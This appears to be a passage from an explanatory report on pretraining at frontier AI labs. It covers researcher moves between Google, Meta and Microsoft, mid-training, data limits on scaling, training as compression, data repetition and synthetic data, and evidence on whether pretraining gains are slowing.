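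Muse Wonder followed in October 2026. In the announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta AI Research attributed the model to further scaling of both pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also offered some evidence that pretraining still matters after years of attention to reasoning. Meta ran an older model, Muse Spark 1.3, and the stronger version of Muse Wonder at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared their scores on the kinds of task that post-training had targeted with their scores on unfamiliar tasks. Both models did better on unfamiliar tasks when they reasoned for longer, but Muse Wonder did better on them than its scores on the targeted tasks would predict, based on the older model's results.

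Meta's explanation is that Muse Wonder's base model, the model that pretraining produces, is larger and stronger, which helps post-training carry over to new problems. This is plausible, but the comparison involves only two models, and their post-training may also differ. A better test would apply the same post-training to base models of several sizes.

It's unclear what Rae did on either Muse model. Meta credits "teams across Meta" in its announcement. His expertise in pretraining and reasoning is relevant to much of what the company describes, but that isn't enough to credit him with any particular result.

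### Borgeaud: from Gemini 3 to coding

Borgeaud stayed at Google. In April 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that he was leading a new team to improve Gemini's coding ability. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* and heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* both summarised the report and described his pretraining role as a former one. Both rely on The Information, so they don't independently confirm his change of role.

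Google formed the team partly because its researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better. The team works on long tasks, such as writing software from scratch, that require a model to read many files and work out what the user wants. Kavukcuoglu and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin were directly involved. Brin told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that could improve itself, since an agent that programs well could eventually do much of an AI researcher's work. Google was also relying more on models trained on its internal code. It can't release those models, but it can use them to speed up its own development.

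In July 2026 The Information reported that the team's work had expanded to "midtraining", a stage between pretraining and post-training. During mid-training, the model still learns by predicting the next token, but the developer changes the mixture of data to emphasise certain skills and often lengthens the passages that the model can read. Glenn Lockwood set out how Microsoft divided the training of MAI-Base-1, the base model for MAI-Thinking-1:

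| Stage | Tokens | Data | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30 trillion | Broad mixture | 16,000 tokens |
| Mid-training, first part | 3.4 trillion | More science, mathematics and code | 64,000 tokens |
| Mid-training, second part | 150 billion | Still more science, mathematics and code | 262,000 tokens |

Mid-training used about a tenth of all the tokens. Microsoft AI says it is meant to build a foundation for the reinforcement learning that follows. It also lets a coding team give the model much more code without repeating all of pretraining.

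Mid-training is close to pretraining, and the same people often do both. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a report on a group of open-source models, lists separate teams for pretraining data and mid-training data. Mikhail Yurochkin leads both, and eight of the eleven people on the pretraining-data team are also on the mid-training one. If Google organises its work similarly, the wider scope brought Borgeaud back towards his earlier field.

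It is unclear from public reports whether Borgeaud still leads the coding team, or who led pretraining for Gemini 4. Feinberg may have led it, since he held the title of pretraining lead in June 2026, but Google has had more than one such lead. Google's August 2026 reorganisation doesn't explain Rae's departure or Borgeaud's takeover of the coding team, because it came after both.

### Hoffmann: Inflection and Microsoft

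Hoffmann joined DeepMind as a research scientist in 2020, after a PhD, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft AI gets a new London hub*. He later left for Inflection AI, a start-up that DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set up in 2022. In March 2024 Suleyman moved to Microsoft to run its new consumer AI division and took most of Inflection's staff with him. The Decoder reported that he took about 60 people, including Hoffmann.

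The next month, Microsoft (2024) announced that Hoffmann would lead a new AI hub in London. The hub would develop language models, the infrastructure for training them and tools for other teams. This job was broader than leading pretraining, since it involved building an office as well as directing research.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited the computing power it could use to train a model of its own, Fortune (2025) reported. So for about a year and a half after Hoffmann's appointment, Microsoft couldn't attempt the largest pretraining runs. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" in November 2025, when he announced a new team to build more advanced models.

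Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. In October 2026 it announced that it had finished pretraining a successor on 16,000 of them in 38 days, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. It is unclear what part Hoffmann had in these models or whether he still runs the London hub.

Another of the Chinchilla paper's equal contributors, Arthur Mensch, co-founded the French AI company Mistral in 2023.

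### What moves with the people

Rae, Hoffmann and Mensch all took experience from DeepMind to other companies, but it is difficult to trace those companies' methods back to them. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 is an example. Microsoft had hired Hoffmann and other people from DeepMind, and the model's team used two ideas from Google. Its usual ratio for architecture experiments was 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter (the parameters a mixture-of-experts model uses for a given token), which it describes as close to the Chinchilla optimum. It also took the arrangement of its attention layers from Gemma 3, a Google model. But Google had published both ideas, so any competent team could have adopted them, and the Microsoft team also borrowed from Nvidia.

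Unpublished knowledge is more likely to depend on the people who have it. A researcher who has watched promising ideas fail at scale can warn a new employer about them, even if nobody wrote up the failures. Feinberg described this judgement as "research taste", a sense of which path is likely to work before anyone has tried it, and said that it takes time to develop. It should transfer well to another laboratory, but software transfers much less well because a departing employee can't take it. If Feinberg is right that Google's distillation research depended on several generations of custom software, a new employer would have to rebuild much of that software before it could use what the employee knew.

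Meta offers the most suggestive evidence that new recruits brought better methods. By its own account, it began to overhaul its AI work in about August 2025, two months after Bloomberg reported Rae's expected move, and it later announced a more than tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency. But Meta recruited many researchers in the same period and also invested heavily in equipment. Because it hasn't published the methods behind Muse Spark, outsiders can't compare them with Google's or tell which recruits, if any, supplied them. The same problem arises at Microsoft, where Hoffmann arrived with about 60 colleagues.

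## Data limits: what Rae and Borgeaud say about further scaling

DeepMind trained Gopher on about an eighth of the text it had collected. Five years later, in December 2025, Borgeaud said on The MAD Podcast that pretraining was moving from an era of "infinite data" to one in which developers are data-limited.

A developer is data-limited when its compute grows faster than its supply of useful new training data. This can happen even when it has trillions of unused tokens, because the best use of its compute would take more tokens than it has. Image researchers in the 2010s routinely worked with limited data, training many times on the same photographs. The problem is new for language model developers, who had the whole web to draw on.

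### How much text a large run needs

At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², and the number of tokens a run needs is

D = 20 × √(C/120)

The need for text therefore grows with the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute takes ten times the text.

| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
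| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.6% |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 6% |
| 10^28 | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 61% |

The 300 trillion in the last column is Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of public text written by people, in tokens, from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024). It counts only text good enough to train on and already allows for several passes over it. The 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. A compute-optimal run would use up the central estimate at about 3 × 10^28 operations. The low and high ends of the interval correspond to 3 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^29 operations, so nobody can say with much confidence when training will reach the limit.

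Overtraining brings the data limit closer. At 100 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^28 operations would need about 410 trillion tokens, more than the central estimate of available text. Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens using only about 6 × 10^24 operations, counting active parameters. The 20-to-1 rule gives fewer than 30 trillion tokens even for a run of 10^26 operations.

In the Chinchilla loss formula, if the amount of training text, D, is fixed, using more compute to train a larger model reduces the size term, A/N^α, but leaves the data term, B/D^β, unchanged. The table uses Epoch AI's refitted constants and leaves out the unavoidable loss.

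| Run | Parameters | Tokens | From limited size | From limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 0.0332 | 0.0292 | 0.0624 |
| 10^28, enough text | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 0.0149 | 0.0126 | 0.0275 |
| 10^28, no new text | 91 trillion | 18 trillion | 0.0067 | 0.0292 | 0.0359 |
| Unlimited compute, no new text | Infinite | 18 trillion | 0 | 0.0292 | 0.0292 |

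With enough text, a hundredfold increase in compute removes 56% of the avoidable loss. Without new text it removes 42%, which is still a large gain, but the model would have to be ten times bigger than the one trained with enough text, and very expensive to run. No model trained on 18 trillion tokens, whatever its size, could match the run that had enough text. The exact figures are unreliable this far beyond the original experiments. The formula also assumes that the model sees each token once. Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models on less than one full pass through the data and left repetition to later work.

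### Borgeaud: scale still helps, but it isn't everything

Borgeaud thinks scaling laws still work, but on The MAD Podcast he described them as evolving. Larger runs still bring gains, he said, while research on architecture and data accounts for more of the progress than it used to. When data is limited, choosing the text, finding small experiments that predict the results of large ones, and measuring those results matter as much as the amount of web text.

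The arithmetic above supports him. While text was plentiful, a method that learned more from each token saved compute, but a developer could buy more compute instead. Once text is scarce, such a method lowers the part of the loss that buying more chips can't reduce.

He called evaluation one of the hardest and most underrated problems in the field, partly because test questions leak into training data, a risk that grows as developers search harder for text.

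Borgeaud was more guarded about synthetic data, the text that models write for other models to learn from, which he regards as powerful and dangerous. A strong model can restate a scarce document in many ways or work through new exercises, but it can also pass its mistakes on to its successor, which then writes the next batch. He wouldn't say how Google uses the reasoning traces of its thinking models, so outsiders can't judge how much such text has already eased the data shortage. His admission that data is limiting is more credible than his forecast that progress has "no end in sight", because he has a professional interest in Gemini's prospects and the admission does not promote them.

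Neither Borgeaud nor Rae appears to have returned to the subject publicly in 2026. Hoffmann's known view comes from the Chinchilla paper, which called for more attention to collecting large datasets and said they were likely to help only if the data was high quality.

### Rae: training as compression

Rae has said little in public about data limits, though he has said a good deal about what a model gets out of its data. In a 2023 talk at Stanford, *Compression for AGI*, he argued that training a language model is a form of lossless compression, in which the original text can be recovered exactly, and that better compression is a sound goal for general intelligence.

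Suppose one computer has to send a large body of text to another. Both have the same short training program and start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions. A token to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is the model's error on that token measured in bits. The receiver has the same predictions, so it can decode the batch. Both computers then train on that batch, arrive at identical parameters and go on to the next one. The total sent is

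size = length of the training program + sum of −log₂ p over all tokens

The sum is the area under the training curve. It doesn't include the size of the finished model, because the receiver rebuilds the parameters itself.

Gopher's 300 billion training tokens were roughly 1.3 terabytes of text. At the model's predicted final loss, they would take about 110 gigabytes to send, a compression ratio of 12 to 1. The true ratio is a little lower because the model's predictions were poor early in training. Gopher's parameters fill about 560 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the sender had to transmit those as well, the ratio would drop to 2 to 1, and a large model would look like a bad way to learn from a small body of text.

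Orseau, Hutter, Veness and other DeepMind researchers (2023) tested finished models as compressors. Chinchilla had learned mostly from text, yet it compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, formats designed for images and sound. When the researchers included the model's parameters in the compressed size, this advantage vanished on a gigabyte of data, because the model is many times larger than the file. This doesn't contradict Rae, because his calculation measures how much a training method learns from its data, not how much data must be sent to give someone a trained model.

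Rae's standard is useful when text is scarce, though his talk was not about scarcity. It counts the model's loss on each token once, when the model first sees it. Rereading old text lowers the total only if it improves predictions of text still to come, so merely memorising the old text doesn't help. The argument doesn't establish that lower loss brings every ability people want. Gopher compressed text better than its smaller relatives but was worse than some of them at abstract algebra.

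### Rae: thinking as another use of compute

By 2025 Rae was working on a different limit, the constant amount of compute that a model spent between reading a question and starting its answer. In *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, Rae (2025) described this as the bottleneck in 2024, following a series of earlier ones in the history of language models. Claude Shannon, who built a simple word-prediction model by hand in 1948, lacked digital text and computers. In the 2000s Google trained models on trillions of tokens, but they could use only a few preceding words because the storage they needed grew exponentially with the length of the passage. Recurrent neural networks could handle longer passages but had to compress them into a memory of fixed size, a restriction that transformers removed.

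A larger model uses more compute on each token, but Rae thought increasing model size was far too coarse a way to add compute. Users might want a thousand or a million times as much computation for a hard problem and very little for an easy one. Thinking allows that range because the model can learn how long to reason, up to tens of thousands of steps. A model with N parameters uses roughly 2N operations per token, so 10,000 tokens of thinking take about as much compute as one token from a model 10,000 times larger, which nobody has enough text to train.

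Thinking is therefore one way to keep using compute when text is scarce, but the reinforcement learning behind it requires problems with checkable answers. Thinking also doesn't make the underlying model better at predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in November 2026 that reasoning in steps does not lower a model's pretraining loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

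Rae presented thinking as an addition to pretraining and said that investing in both multiplies the gains. His main evidence was a chart on which Gemini models that spent more compute per problem scored higher in mathematics, code and science. The models also differed in their pretraining, so the effect of thinking is hard to isolate. A cleaner comparison uses USA Mathematical Olympiad problems to test Gemini 2.5 Pro against Deep Think, which runs several long chains of reasoning on the same underlying model. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked at about the 50th percentile of human participants, and Deep Think reached the 65th. Later models have scored far higher than both.

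Rae came closest to discussing data at the end of the talk, when he cited Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who developed a great deal of new mathematics after working through a single textbook. Rae hoped models could be "incredibly data efficient" in the same way, starting from a small body of knowledge and thinking about it for millions of tokens, but he gave no results.

### Will a shortage of data slow pretraining?

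The argument that data will limit further scaling depends on three premises: compute-optimal training needs ever more data, the supply of useful data grows more slowly than compute, and repeated or synthetic data is less useful than new text written by people.

The Chinchilla results imply that larger compute budgets call for more data, and later checks did not overturn this. But the rule describes how to reach a given loss with the least compute when text is freely available. A developer without enough text can use more compute to reach the same loss, as the run with a 91-trillion-parameter model illustrates, or move compute into reinforcement learning and thinking. Better text also lowers the number of tokens a model needs. The rule therefore holds as a statement about efficiency, but it doesn't imply that pretraining will halt when text runs short.

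The second premise is probably true of public text, because people don't write more when data centres get larger. Jeff Dean, a co-lead of Gemini, has nonetheless said that he doesn't quite believe pretraining data is running out, because Google has trained Gemini on only a portion of its video. There is a lot of video, but it's unclear how much a model can learn about law or algebra from an hour of it, and Dean gave no figures. He has also said that text written by weaker models is spreading across the web and can harm training. The useful part of the web can therefore shrink even as the web grows. Dean said Google spends plenty of time filtering data.

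Researchers have tested the third premise most directly. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, and varied how often each model saw the same text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. The team replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

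D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. The formula gives these values for repetition:

| Passes over the same text | Worth in new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the original |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.6 times |
| 40 | 15.2 times |
| Unlimited | 16.4 times |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. Compute-optimal training needs text only in proportion to the square root of compute, so four passes can support almost 16 times as much compute. Further passes help less and less, and after 40, more repetition adds almost nothing.

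That ceiling depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, more passes and larger models eventually made the results worse, because the models memorised the text. The team then used about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation. With that change, increasing the model size kept lowering the loss. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further. Together, these changes gave a projected loss that the usual method would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach. Running several models takes more compute, but the team distilled them into a single model an eighth of the size that kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

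The result is striking, but the dataset was about 90,000 times smaller than the 18 trillion tokens of a compute-optimal run at 10^26 operations. The team only predicts that the savings persist with more text. If they do, the 2023 table understates how much a developer can get from a fixed supply of text.

Findings on synthetic data depend on how researchers use it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of models on the output of the one before. Rare words and facts disappeared first, and eventually the text degenerated. This is an extreme form of the loop that worries Borgeaud. Developers normally keep the human text, and rewriting it works much better. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese laboratory Moonshot compared ways of teaching a model facts from Wikipedia. A model trained on ten passes over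 the original text scored 23.8% on a test of factual questions, while one trained on a single pass over ten different rewordings scored 28.9%. The rewordings helped the model learn facts already in the source, but they can't add knowledge that nobody has written down.

The supply of text limits large training runs, but repeating data, regularising more strongly and rewording existing text each ease that limit. No one has published their combined effect at the scale of a leading model.

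### Is pretraining slowing down?

The disagreement became public in November 2025, with the release of Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals, another co-lead of Gemini, wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any his team had seen, and that there were "no walls in sight". The same month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was beginning. He expected a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform what models can do. He had explained why in a conference talk a year earlier, saying that compute keeps growing but the supply of data does not, because there is only one internet.

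Vinyals and Sutskever each hold a view that suits his employer. They also disagree less than it seems, because Vinyals was describing one generation of models and Sutskever was describing the gain from the next hundredfold increase in scale. Dean has attributed Gemini 3 to many small ideas, worth perhaps 3%, 5% or 8% each. Twenty improvements of 5% compound to a factor of about 2.7, so research can produce a big jump in pretraining. Both Sutskever and Borgeaud expect progress to come from research.

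A year later, Pachocki (2026) provided much better evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which released OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. He described pretraining as training a compressor, much as Rae had in 2023. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed sample of code from its codebase that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. According to overfeed.news, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76.

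The loss has also begun to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare support for that view from a closed laboratory.

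On this measure he is right, and the claim that gains from pretraining had already stalled by 2025 looks wrong. But the measure is narrow, since a model can get better at predicting OpenAI's code because its developers trained it on more code, without improving as much elsewhere. Developers can also generate new code and check that it works, so code may be among the last areas to run short of data. And the curve doesn't show whether compute, data or better methods caused the acceleration.

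In October 2026 Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. By contrast, Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling law and now chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a model needs at most 18 trillion tokens, a small part of the estimated stock of public text, so Anthropic could make large advances well before it ran short.

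Google's capability index and Anthropic's account both reflect reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The effects of compute and methods are also hard to separate in principle. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that adopts the method while enlarging its runs could credit most of that gain to either change. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the measurements that would separate the two effects.
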